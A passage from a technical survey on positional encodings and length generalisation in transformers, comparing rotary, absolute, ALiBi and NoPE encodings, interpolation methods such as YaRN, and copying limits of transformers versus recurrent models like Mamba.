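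*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) disputes how much such results mean. With an unsuitable base, a model can keep its perplexity low on long texts and still fail to retrieve information from far back. Perplexity can miss this failure because predicting the next word often depends mostly on the last few sentences. The paper argues that unseen angles don't fully account for long-context ability. It proposes that a rotary model's tendency to attend more to similar tokens than to random ones weakens with distance, and that a larger base slows the decline. Each context length therefore requires a minimum base.

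The critical dimension helps identify which pairs will reach new angles, but it doesn't give the length at which a model stops working. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) also warns against using formulas based on the critical dimension as a hard limit across models.

### Attention dilution

Even if every angle occurred in training, a longer text leaves less attention weight for the relevant token, because softmax weights must add up to one and each extra token takes a positive share. This effect is called attention dilution.

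Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dilution is unavoidable when scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, then with n tokens and the ordinary form of softmax,

weight on any one token ≤ e^δ / n

so the weight eventually falls towards zero as n grows. They extend the proof to transformers whose inputs come from a finite set of possible values.

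How soon this matters depends on the attention head. Veličković and colleagues ran a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average difference of 5.69. Since e^5.69 is about 296, a head with that difference can give no token more than about 7% of its attention at that length. The largest difference was 14.78, and since e^14.78 is about 2.6 million, a head with that difference could in principle stay focused on one token among hundreds of thousands.

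With softmax, extra tokens take some weight from existing ones under every encoding, but ALiBi limits the loss for nearby tokens. Its penalty grows without bound as distance increases, so the proof's assumption about scores doesn't hold for ALiBi. With a slope of 1/2 and equal content scores, the current token keeps about 39% of the weight however long the text becomes. But distant tokens get almost none, even if one of them contains the answer.

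Lowering the softmax temperature means dividing the scores by a smaller number, which increases the differences between them and so counteracts dilution. Veličković and colleagues propose adapting the temperature to each input. Setting it to zero, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, can make a trained model worse, because on large inputs that token is sometimes the wrong one.

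### A copying task that separates the causes

Singh and colleagues built a task small enough to show these effects separately. The model reads a sequence of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20 and must copy the token K places before the last. Random guessing is right 5% of the time. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, then tested it on sequences of up to 48.

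With K = 1, both rotary and learned absolute encoding reached an accuracy of 1.00 within the training range. At length 48, rotary encoding still scored 0.83 and learned absolute encoding about 0.07, averaged over eight random seeds. The rotary head attended most to the correct distance in every run and at every length, while the absolute head attended to some position inside the training range, wherever the target was.

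With the absolute encoding, accuracy on longer sequences stayed near chance whether training used no weight decay, a little or a lot. Singh and colleagues also tried stretching the table of trained vectors over the longer sequence, reusing the last vector, and rescaling the position numbers, but none of these helped.

To check that the result wasn't limited to such a tiny model, they trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to copy a whole sequence shifted by three places. At length 48, rotary encoding scored 1.00 and learned absolute encoding scored 0.37. The 0.37 is an average over all positions. The model was accurate at the 16 trained positions, a third of the sequence, and guessed at the rest. Its scores of 0.66 at length 24 and 0.51 at length 32 are also close to the fraction of positions that were trained. A tester who looks only at the average could mistake a complete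 failure at new positions for a gradual decline.

Singh and colleagues also tried two other encodings based on distance.

- ALiBi scored about 0.97 at every length with K = 1, but only 0.11 to 0.13 with K = 2. Its penalty always favours the nearer token, so a single head can't pick out the one behind it.
- A T5-style encoding learned to pick out any distance, but its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.44 on longer sequences, because all far tokens share one trained number and dilute the target's weight together.

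ALiBi fails at K = 2 because the encoding can't express the rule, so this isn't really a failure of length generalisation. A comparison that used only K = 1 would have ranked ALiBi above rotary encoding.

For the rotary models, Singh and colleagues derive that the weight on the target should fall with sequence length L roughly as

weight = 1 / (α + c(L − 1))

where α and c are constants fitted to the measurements. With K = 3 they found α = 1.00 and c = 0.0096. At length 16 the weight is 1/(1.00 + 0.0096 × 15) = 1/1.144, or 0.87. At length 48 it is 1/(1.00 + 0.0096 × 47) = 1/1.451, or 0.69. The table applies the same calculation to all three values of K.

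| K | α | c | Weight at length 16 | Weight at length 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.0220 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.0067 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.0096 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

These figures are attention weights, not accuracies. With K = 2, rotary accuracy was 1.00 at length 48, since a token with about 70% of the weight easily outweighs the others. With K = 1, the weight drops to about half, which probably explains why accuracy fell to 0.83.

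The rate of dilution under rotary encoding varies with the model's width and the lengths it was trained on. With K = 2, doubling the width from 64 to 128 cut c from 0.0070 to 0.0004, and training on lengths of 8 to 32 instead of 8 to 16 cut it from 0.0070 to 0.0021. Each figure comes from a single run, and the curve fits less well for the longer training range, but the differences are large.

Softmax causes the dilution, but accuracy beyond the trained length was much worse when Singh and colleagues replaced it with a linear version of attention that uses the raw scores. With K = 2, the linear model's accuracy was 0.96 at the trained length and 0.07 at length 48, while the softmax model stayed at 1.00. The linear model had fitted the distances in its training data but had not learned scores that stayed low at other distances.

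The task favors rotary encoding in one respect, because the target is always one, two or three places back. Those distances occurred in training, so longer inputs only add competitors at new distances. In a real document, the relevant passage may itself be at a distance that never occurred in training. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that large rotary models get worse beyond their training length.

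### How interpolation brings the angles back

Position interpolation, proposed by Chen and colleagues, rescales the positions in a long text to fit the range used in training. If the trained length is L tokens and the new text has L′, the token at position m gets the rotation for position mL/L′.

Extending the earlier example from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens halves every position. The slowest pair then turns by 0.95 radians over the whole text, as it did in training. Token 101 gets position 50.5, which didn't occur in training but lies between two positions that did. Chen and colleagues prove that the score at such a point stays close to the scores on either side. The worst case their proof allows is about 600 times smaller than the one for unfamiliar distances, although actual scores could be far from either limit.

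Without further training, interpolation reduced the LLaMA model's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from above 1,000 to below 20. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it was 6.95, slightly lower than the original model's at 2,048 tokens. Fine-tuning on longer texts without interpolation only increased the usable length from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens, even after more than 10,000 steps.

However, interpolation slows every pair, including fast ones that didn't need it. In the example, the fastest pair now turns by half a radian between neighbouring tokens instead of a full radian, so neighbours are harder to tell apart. Peng and colleagues report that models extended this way began to deteriorate at around eight times their original length, even after fine-tuning.

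YaRN, a method by Peng and colleagues, treats the pairs differently depending on how many turns they complete in training. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend the following settings, where s is the factor by which the text gets longer.

- A pair that completes less than one turn slows down by the full factor s, as in ordinary interpolation.
- A pair that completes more than 32 turns keeps its speed.
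- A pair in between, with r turns, gets the speed (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ, where γ = (r − 1)/31.

In the example with s = 2, the 14 slowest pairs run at half speed because they would otherwise reach new angles. The 26 fastest pairs, which distinguish neighbours, don't change. The remaining 24 run at speeds in between. Pair 40, for instance, completes about 4.1 turns in training and runs at 55% of its old speed.

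YaRN also addresses dilution by multiplying all scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)². This factor is 1.14 for a text twice the trained length and 1.63 for one sixteen times that length. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying values on LLaMA models, and similar values worked fairly well on Llama 2.

If the factor s is fixed in advance, a large value hurts performance on short texts and a small one fails on long texts. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses s from the current length. The method keeps exact positions for nearby tokens and lets groups of distant tokens share a position number. When a model trained at a length of 32,768 tokens reads a text of 100,000, each group has four tokens. If the text fits within the trained length, the model works exactly as it would without the method.

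Huo and Li (2026) argue in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* that interpolation only delays the failure, because any scheme that gives each token its own number eventually runs out of trained numbers. They cycle through 256 positions in layers that attend to at most the previous 256 tokens, and combine these with layers that attend to the whole text but have no positional encoding. After training on 768 tokens, perplexity stayed nearly flat up to about 16,000 tokens, but rose sharply for the same network with ordinary rotary encoding.

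Unseen angles don't easily explain that difference, though. In a layer where each token attends to at most the previous 256 tokens, every distance also occurs in training. By the two-line derivation, ordinary rotary scores in that layer shouldn't depend on how far into the text the tokens are. Another cause, such as rounding errors at high position numbers, may be responsible.

### What rotary encoding can keep stable

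Rescaling the angles also can't remove a conflict between two requirements for rotary scores. The scores should rank tokens by content regardless of distance, but they should also change enough from one position to the next to tell neighbours apart. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) prove in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope* that these requirements become incompatible beyond a certain text length.

Two possible failures are semantic reversal and positional insensitivity. In a semantic reversal, moving two keys from distance zero to the same greater distance from the query changes which one scores higher, although their content hasn't changed. For example, if the query is "country", the key "France" scores higher than "chair" at distance zero, but "chair" scores higher at the greater distance. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token changes its score by less than some threshold, relative to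 the overall size of the terms in the score.

The fast pairs help distinguish neighbouring tokens, but over a long text they rotate thousands of times, so their contribution to the score swings up and down almost like random noise and can reverse a ranking. The slow pairs keep rankings stable but barely change from one token to the next. In a model with base 500,000 and a context of 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one.

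As the context grows, more of the pairs behave like noise. The remaining slow pairs contribute less and less to telling neighbours apart, so the fast pairs need a larger share of the score. A larger share raises the minimum rate of reversals that the proof allows. Wu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, there is a length M_max beyond which one of two things must happen:

- the ranking reverses at more than a chosen share δ of distances, or
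- no one-token move changes the score by as much as the chosen threshold ζ.

This result applies to one fixed comparison between two keys in a single attention head, and M_max depends on the tolerances δ and ζ, so it does not establish a maximum context length for rotary models. A model has many heads, and some could specialise in content while others track position. Wu and colleagues suggest designing models this way.

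Wu and colleagues also tested whether existing models can make better use of the trade-off. Without retraining the models, they weakened or strengthened the fast pairs in selected heads, or stopped those pairs from rotating, depending on which failure seemed more likely on a task. Accuracy improved in 63% of 49 task settings for Qwen3-8B and 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by up to 20 and 25 percentage points respectively. These gains are probably overstated, because they tried several strengths and report the best result on the same examples. Still, some of the errors these models make on long texts seem to come from how their heads weight the fast and slow pairs, which can be adjusted without replacing the encoding.

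## Comparing rotary, absolute and absent positional encodings on longer inputs

The formulas show where a model will meet positions or angles that training didn't cover, but not how much accuracy it will lose there. To measure the loss, researchers train the same model several times with different encodings and test each version on longer inputs. The published results seem contradictory, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task and in how far past the trained length the researchers tested. Rotary encoding did well on Singh and colleagues' copying task, came near the bottom of a 2023 ranking, and scored zero at twice the trained length in a November 2026 study.

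### How to run the comparison

1. Train one model per encoding, and keep the layers, data, number of steps and other settings the same.
2. Repeat each training run with several random seeds.
3. Test every model at many lengths, including the trained ones, and plot accuracy against length. An average over all lengths can hide a sudden collapse.
4. Test saved copies from different stages of training, because accuracy on long inputs can fall while accuracy on short ones is still rising.
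5. Report all the runs, or the average and the spread. If only the best run is reported, say how many runs there were.

Random seeds affect results on longer inputs more than they affect most experiments. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100. Ten of the models had the same encoding and saw the same training examples in the same order, differing only in their starting weights. All ten had almost no training error and added new numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. At 100 digits, the best model was right more than 98% of the time, while two were almost never right. Changing the order of the examples also made a large difference, even with the same starting weights.

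When results vary this much, the best run is a poor guide to a typical one. Suppose a fifth of training runs with some encoding succeed on longer inputs. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, compared with 49% for three runs. A tester who reports the best run could therefore make an encoding look better by training more models.

The best run can still show whether an encoding can work at all. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares nine encodings this way. It trains on problems of up to 32 items, tests at sizes up to 256, and scores each encoding by the greatest length that any of five seeds reached.

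### The ranking that unsettled opinion

Before 2023, most researchers believed that encodings based on distance handle longer inputs better than absolute ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on transformers with about 107 million parameters, using the same settings for every encoding and three seeds for each encoding and task pair.

They used ten tasks. Two asked the model to copy or reverse a list of words. Six involved arithmetic or logic, such as adding numbers, sorting them, or deciding whether a list contains an even number of 1s. The other two were existing datasets in which the model follows commands such as "jump twice and run left". For the eight tasks they built, training examples had lengths of up to 20 and test examples up to 40. An answer counted only if all of it was correct.

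Most models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths. On longer inputs, the average ranking was roughly as follows.

- Models with no positional encoding (NoPE) matched or beat all the others.
- The T5 encoding, which learns one number for each range of distances, was the best explicit encoding.
- ALiBi, which penalises distant tokens, came in the middle.
- Rotary and sinusoidal absolute encoding did poorly.

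Although rotary encoding's scores depend only on distance, it surprisingly behaved more like the absolute encoding than like the other distance-based ones. Leaving out the encoding also adds no computation, whereas the T5 encoding can make a model almost twice as slow.

The ranking is limited because an average rank doesn't show how large the gaps are, and because each model learned a single artificial task from scratch. The generated tests also stopped at twice the trained length, which matters for NoPE.

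Zhou and colleagues reached a different conclusion on addition. Their best encoding was FIRE, which learns a function of

log(c · distance + 1) / log(c · position + 1)

where c is a learned number and position is that of the token doing the looking. (For early positions, a learned minimum replaces the position.) This ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is, so longer inputs don't take it outside that range. In the best of ten runs, FIRE was nearly perfect at 100 digits, while NoPE, rotary encoding and another distance-based encoding visibly declined beyond 60.

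But those results also depended on how the sums were written. The digits were in reverse order so that the model could start with the units, and a letter before each digit marked its place. With these markers, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (before reversal). Without them, every encoding failed on longer sums, and NoPE and FIRE did poorly even at 40 digits, within the trained range. Inserting random spaces between digits helped rotary encoding slightly and hurt NoPE and FIRE. A ranking of encodings from one data format may therefore not hold in another.

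The ranking of encodings can also change with the question. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. They recorded the length up to which a model made no mistakes, averaged over five seeds and three learning rates.

When models had to decide whether a string starts with a certain letter, NoPE reached an average length of 470.5. Rotary models reached between 146.9 and 402.9, depending on the base that sets their rotation speeds. When the letter had to be at the end, rotary encoding did better than NoPE at six of the seven bases tested. The common base of 10,000 gave the lowest average of the seven on both tasks. Jerad and colleagues suggest that rotary encoding helps a model look a fixed, short distance back but interferes with using distant information regardless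 of its position.

### Retrieval from texts of up to 512,000 tokens

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested encodings at much greater lengths. They trained 345-million-parameter models on about 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and turned 5% of the samples into retrieval exercises. In the simplest test, the model had to find one item hidden in a long text.

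The comparison used HiLS, a form of sparse attention. A HiLS model attends to the last 512 tokens and to up to 32 blocks of about 64 tokens that it selects at each layer, rather than to every earlier token. One of the encodings was HoPE, which is only partly rotary. It keeps the rotary pairs that complete a full turn within 4,096 tokens and stops the slower ones from rotating. Every pair that still rotates completes at least two turns during training, so longer inputs produce no new angles.

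They also tried HoPE with ordinary full attention and two sparse designs, NSA and DashAttention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the single-item test.

| Attention design | Encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS | Rotary | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HiLS | None | 99 | 92 | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| HiLS | T5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 |
| HiLS | Partly rotary (HoPE) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
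| Full attention | Partly rotary (HoPE) | 100 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| NSA | Partly rotary (HoPE) | 89 | 61 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| DashAttention | Partly rotary (HoPE) | 85 | 71 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

With full attention, ordinary rotary encoding also scored 0% at 16K, while HoPE scored 99%. Stopping the slow pairs from rotating was enough to raise the length at which the model failed from 16K to beyond 32K.

The T5 encoding looks almost as good as HoPE in the table, but harder tests show a larger difference. One test required the model to follow a chain of variable assignments through the text. The T5 model's score fell from 81% at 8K to 27% at 512K, while the HoPE model's fell from 73% to 52%, a difference that the single-item test alone would not have shown.

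YaRN, which further slows the slowly rotating pairs and sharpens attention, restored much of the rotary models' retrieval without retraining. With full attention, the single-item score rose from 0% to 99% at 16K, 92% at 32K and 44% at 128K. With HiLS, the score reached 71% at 128K. The gains were much smaller on the variable-tracking test, where neither model scored above 21% beyond the trained length.

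YaRN changes both the angles and the sharpness, so its success doesn't show how much each contributes. Hu and colleagues also tested a change to the sharpness alone. In the full-attention HoPE model, they multiplied queries beyond position 8,192 by a factor that grows slowly with position and reaches about 1.21 at 64K. This raised the single-item score at 64K from 1% to 100%, which suggests that attention dilution was a major reason the model had failed at that length. At 128K the model found a single item 98% of the time, but only 48% of the time when the text contained several similar items.

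Dilution doesn't explain every failure. Attention spread out only slightly more in the NSA model than in the HiLS model, but NSA often ranked the wrong blocks first. On the single-item test at 64K, at least one layer ranked the block with the answer first 10% of the time in NSA and 98% in HiLS. The method for selecting tokens, as well as the encoding, therefore affects how long an input a model can handle.

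### Why NoPE gets worse with more training

The NoPE model's failure is harder to explain because it has no rotary angles. Hu and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to work out a token's position from the model's internal state. The probes recovered positions within the first 8K tokens much better for NoPE than for HoPE. Probes fitted to that range stayed fairly accurate in the middle layers up to about 16K, then got worse at roughly the length where retrieval failed.

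The NoPE model apparently learned its own position signal, which worked only near the trained lengths. This signal got stronger with training. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the model's average score over the three retrieval tests rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8K, but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128K.

The earlier version of the NoPE model handled texts sixteen times the trained length moderately well, but the later version couldn't handle them at all, so testing only one would have given a misleading picture of NoPE. The architecture and data were the same, so this part of the failure depends on how long the model was trained. The performance of Vasylenko and colleagues' transformers on long texts also peaked and then declined.

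The experiments use fairly small models, and Hu and colleagues base the link between position signals and retrieval on only three versions of HiLS. They also don't report how much their results vary between random seeds, and Zhou and colleagues found that this variation was large on addition.

### How far the findings really conflict

The 2023 and 2026 studies agree on NoPE at the lengths they both tested. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested up to twice the trained length, and at that ratio Hu and colleagues also found that NoPE did much better than rotary encoding, 92% to 0%. NoPE's collapse came at four times the trained length and beyond.

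The poor results for absolute encoding come from two versions that fail for different reasons. Singh and colleagues tested learned vectors, which are untrained at new positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested sinusoidal encoding and found that rotary encoding behaves like it. Their finding doesn't contradict the large gap that Singh and colleagues found between rotary and learned absolute encoding.

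The word "copying" also covers different tasks. In the tasks of Singh and colleagues, the target was never more than three places back, a distance the model had always seen in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues asked the model to repeat a list. To repeat each word, the model must look back about 20 words in a 20-word list and about 40 in a 40-word list, so a list longer than any in training always requires a new distance.

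One simple explanation is that rotary models succeed when the target is at a familiar distance and fail when it isn't. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested a similar idea with the length fixed at 256 tokens. Their models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was between 15 and 25 tokens in training and could be shorter or longer in the test. Rotary encoding did worst at unfamiliar delays and NoPE did best. The rotary models' training had included all the angles, but not copying from the unfamiliar distances.

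The result supports the idea that unfamiliar target distances hurt rotary models, and shows that new angles aren't the only cause. But NoPE isn't always the best choice, because in smaller models it struggled to learn the task even at trained delays, while rotary encoding and ALiBi were much more stable. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs, although they found only minor differences between runs.

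Failure at distances not seen in training doesn't fully explain Hu and colleagues' rotary results. If the hidden items are spread evenly through a 16K text, about half are within 8K tokens of the question, a distance covered in training. A model that failed only at new distances would still find those and score about 50%, but the rotary models scored 0%. Distant tokens other than the target must also interfere, perhaps by drawing attention away from it with extreme scores, as Chen and colleagues' analysis of new angles would suggest.

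Singh and colleagues' longer inputs also contained tokens at new distances, but their rotary models did well. This may be because a rule such as "look three places back" can rely on the fast pairs, which only repeat angles seen in training. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some attention heads in Gemma 7B use the fast pairs to attend to the current or previous token. Finding an item by its content probably depends more on the slow pairs. This would also explain why HoPE, which stops the slow pairs from rotating, helped so much.

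### Which tasks can generalise at all

Some tasks are hard on longer inputs under every common encoding. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formally describe which ones, using a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. In the version with positional information, it can also check tokens a fixed distance back and use a token's place in a repeating cycle of positions.

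Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is a task that passes. The program has three lines:

- ones = the number of 1s so far
- zeros = the number of 0s so far
- answer = yes if zeros + 1 ≤ ones

The same program works at every length. A transformer can do something similar by attending equally to all tokens and checking whether the average is above one half.

Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. They split the input into two halves of N tokens each. For any task with a C-RASP program, the model can compute everything in the second half from only C · log N bits of information about the first half, where C doesn't depend on N. Copying N random bits requires all N bits, which is more than C · log N when N is large.

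Suppose C is 50 and the logarithm has base 2. At N = 100 the formula allows 332 bits, which is more than enough. At N = 10,000 it allows 664 bits, far fewer than the 10,000 needed. A model may therefore copy short strings perfectly using a method that can't work on long ones. Copying a string in which no token repeats is easier and does pass, because the model can find the only earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it.

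Huang and colleagues prove that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner will eventually generalise from inputs of length n/2 to length n. This learner fits all the shorter inputs perfectly and prefers simple solutions. The proof doesn't establish how long the training inputs must be, and real training may not find the same solution.

The predictions held up in experiments, though. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Of the 17 formal languages tested, the models generalised on the 13 that had a program and failed on the four that had none.

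The theory covers NoPE and learned absolute encoding. It may seem odd that learned absolute encoding passes any of these tests, given how completely it failed for Singh and colleagues. The difference is in the training. Huang and colleagues placed each short input at a random starting position, so the vectors for later positions got trained too. (NoPE gets a guarantee for fewer tasks, those whose programs need no positional information.)

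The results for rotary encoding and ALiBi are less settled. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 proof that C-RASP with positional information can also express transformers with these encodings, and conclude that the same failures should occur. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also describes ALiBi as fitting the framework well, but rotary encoding as harder to capture. Formal accounts often assume that rotary angles repeat after a fixed whole number of positions, but Jerad and colleagues prove that ordinary rotary angles never repeat exactly. When they built a rotary encoding that did repeat, transformers using it recognised strings of even length perfectly up to 500 letters, while those using ordinary rotary encoding failed to generalise perfectly at any base they tried.

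C-RASP also helps to explain Zhou and colleagues' results. No C-RASP program can add numbers of any length, but their models did it once the letters marked each digit's place. Kraus and colleagues prove that giving each place its own marker, from a set that grows with the problem, can let models learn to do tasks at greater lengths when this would otherwise be impossible. Without such markers, letting a model write out its reasoning isn't enough, at least for the hardest problems. Changing the input format can thus remove a failure that looks like a property of the architecture.

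### Copying in frontier models

Large commercial models also have trouble with copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat two-symbol strings of 128 to about 4,000 tokens, and to turn a list of up to 500 measurements into a Python list. The models often made mistakes even though these inputs were far shorter than their limits, and accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%.

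Wen and colleagues built strings of length 1,000 by repeating a short block, then flipped some symbols at random. The more of the repeated blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. An attacker could exploit this by supplying data full of repeated patterns.

Wen and colleagues think the models mix two methods. One tracks positions, and the other finds the last few symbols in the original and copies whatever came next. The second method goes wrong when the same few symbols occur in several places. The attention patterns in a small rotary model showed signs of both methods.

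They blame the positional encoding because the distance back to the right symbol depends on the string's length, whereas rotary encoding favours fixed distances. They prove that a one-layer transformer cannot copy all binary strings of up to five symbols if its encoding depends only on distance, which covers rotary encoding, ALiBi and NoPE. Two layers with rotary encoding are enough in principle, so training must also contribute to the failure.

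In their own experiments, they trained transformers with one or twelve layers on strings of up to 100 symbols. Models with rotary encoding, ALiBi, NoPE or a mixture of rotary and NoPE layers all failed to generalise to longer strings. At trained lengths, models trained on evenly random strings copied those perfectly but did poorly on less random ones. Including less random strings in the training data fixed this, but the models still failed on longer strings.

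As an alternative, Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, with a new row after every line break. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, matching symbols share a column, however long the string is. A one-layer model with this encoding copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in training. This is strong evidence that the encoding matters, but the advantage largely disappears when something other than a line break separates the original from the copy. Another version, which learns where the rows begin, keeps the advantage.

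The evidence against the commercial models' encodings is weaker, because Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their own 1.4-billion-parameter model on copying before comparing it with the commercial models. Qwen3-8B, an open model with rotary encodings, is a fairer comparison because they fine-tuned it on the same data, and it still made copying errors.

### Length skills that carry over between tasks

Rotary encoding has an advantage that does not show up in single-task comparisons. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two or three related tasks at once, with short examples of the main task and longer examples of the others. For instance, a model learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to subtract numbers of up to 32. It could then often add numbers of up to about 32 digits, which a model trained only on addition could not do.

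Training on longer inputs wasn't enough by itself for the skill to transfer to addition. It didn't transfer when the longer task was unrelated to addition and only required copying the first number. When it did transfer, the model usually used many of the same attention heads for both tasks.

Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment without positional encoding and found that the skills carried over much less well than with rotary encoding. This could partly explain why rotary models do better in practice than their results on isolated tasks suggest, since a language model learns many related tasks from texts of different lengths. Fine-tuned versions of SmolLM, a small language model, also handled longer sums and mazes better when they had trained on more ordinary text before fine-tuning.

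However, the effect isn't reliable. It varied noticeably across five seeds and fluctuated during training. When Nevermann and Gros trained two kinds of delayed copying together, they found mostly the opposite for rotary encoding. Each task made the other worse at unfamiliar delays, while models with NoPE or ALiBi mostly benefited at moderate ones. Their two tasks differed in which tokens to copy and in the range of delays, so the results may depend on how closely the tasks match.

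### Hybrids and current models

Rotary encoding is still the standard in large open language models, but many newer ones no longer use it in every layer. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a shift towards hybrids that combine different kinds of attention. Gemma4 and GPT-OSS combine full attention with attention limited to a window of nearby tokens. Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K3 combine full attention with linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size. Kimi-K3 has no explicit positional encoding in its full-attention layers. The survey covers open models, so it doesn't show which encodings the leading closed models use.

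Hybrid models use rotary layers to handle nearby tokens, at distances seen in training, and NoPE layers to attend to the whole text. Liu and colleagues tested this in models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 4K-token texts. They limited the rotary layers to the nearest 4K tokens and sharpened attention in the NoPE layers as the text grew. On long texts, this worked significantly better than stretching the rotary angles, and it required no further training.

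Increasing the share of attention heads with no positional encoding (NoPE) did not always improve results. When Liu and colleagues varied the proportions within each layer, three rotary heads for every NoPE head worked best in most cases. Hybrids with short attention windows initially did best on texts longer than any in training, but they fell behind hybrids with linear attention after further training on 32K-token texts.

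The hybrid that Huo and Li trained on 768-token texts also did well at retrieval. It picked out the right passkey from 16K-token texts at least 99% of the time, compared with 13 to 14% for ordinary rotary encoding and at most 42% for YaRN. This was a small model, and perplexity on a novel still rose to about 100 at 16K, so finding a passkey doesn't mean a model can read the whole text well.

The usual method for extending existing rotary models is still to rescale the angles, often with some training on longer texts. Rescaling can also change which encoding performs best. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes rotary encoding with learned rotation speeds. It degrades faster than ordinary rotary encoding past the trained length, but when both use YaRN, it retrieves hidden items more accurately at every length tested, up to 32K. Testers should therefore compare encodings both with and without the extension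 method used in practice.

With a better encoding, most designs still fail, but at greater lengths. YaRN raised the score of Hu and colleagues' full-attention rotary model from 0% to 92% at 32K, but the model still missed more than half of the single items at 128K. The strongest evidence that the failure can be eliminated comes from HiLS with HoPE, which found 99% of single items at 64 times the trained length, though its falling score on variable tracking suggests that it also has a limit. Copying repetitive strings is a separate problem, because models get it wrong at lengths well within their limits. In Wen and colleagues' tests, neither leaving out the encoding nor mixing rotary and NoPE layers solved it.

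## Comparing transformers with recurrent, hybrid and diffusion language models

A new positional encoding can change the input length at which a transformer fails, but the model still attends to earlier tokens. A recurrent model processes the text once and keeps only a fixed-size memory, so it should fail on different inputs.

A recurrent model should struggle to repeat an arbitrarily long text, because its fixed-size memory can't hold it all. Following a long chain of changes should be hard for a transformer, because it may take more steps than the model's fixed number of layers allows. Hybrid models, which contain both kinds of layer, might manage both tasks.

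### Copying a long string

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the limit on recurrent models by counting. Once a model has read a text, everything it writes depends only on its memory. If the memory has S possible states, the model can produce at most S different outputs, so it can copy at most S different texts. With a vocabulary of D tokens there are D^L texts of length L, so for random texts

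share copied correctly ≤ S / D^L

Suppose the memory is 1,000 32-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the memory can hold 2,050 tokens. The model can copy at most about one in 40,000 random texts that are 2,051 tokens long.

A transformer still has access to the whole text and only needs to find its place. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that does this by matching the last few tokens, and Wen and colleagues suspect that commercial models use the same method. Suppose the model is copying "p d a p k" and has written "p d a p". The letter "p" occurs twice in the original, followed once by "d" and once by "k", but "a p" occurs only once, so the next letter must be "k".

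This method fails only if the text repeats a run of tokens as long as the one the model matches. In random text, the chance of such a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ, where L is the length of the text, D is the number of possible tokens and n is the length of the run. With 1,000 random letters, the bound is about 8% for runs of five and 0.3% for runs of six. Trained transformers seem to use a similar method, because their accuracy dropped when the strings contained repeated runs of five or more tokens.

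Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. They also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy fell to zero almost immediately for Mamba and for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, but fell gradually for the transformers. One transformer with a modified version of ALiBi stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

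Mamba had enough memory to copy these strings, so the counting argument doesn't explain these failures. A random string of 100 letters takes up 470 bits, which fits in fifteen 32-bit numbers. Mamba just hadn't learned a way of using its memory that worked on longer strings. Recurrent models therefore have trouble learning to copy strings much shorter than the longest their memory could hold.

The difference also shows up in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, by putting a phone book in the prompt and asking for someone's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than Pythia models of the same size.

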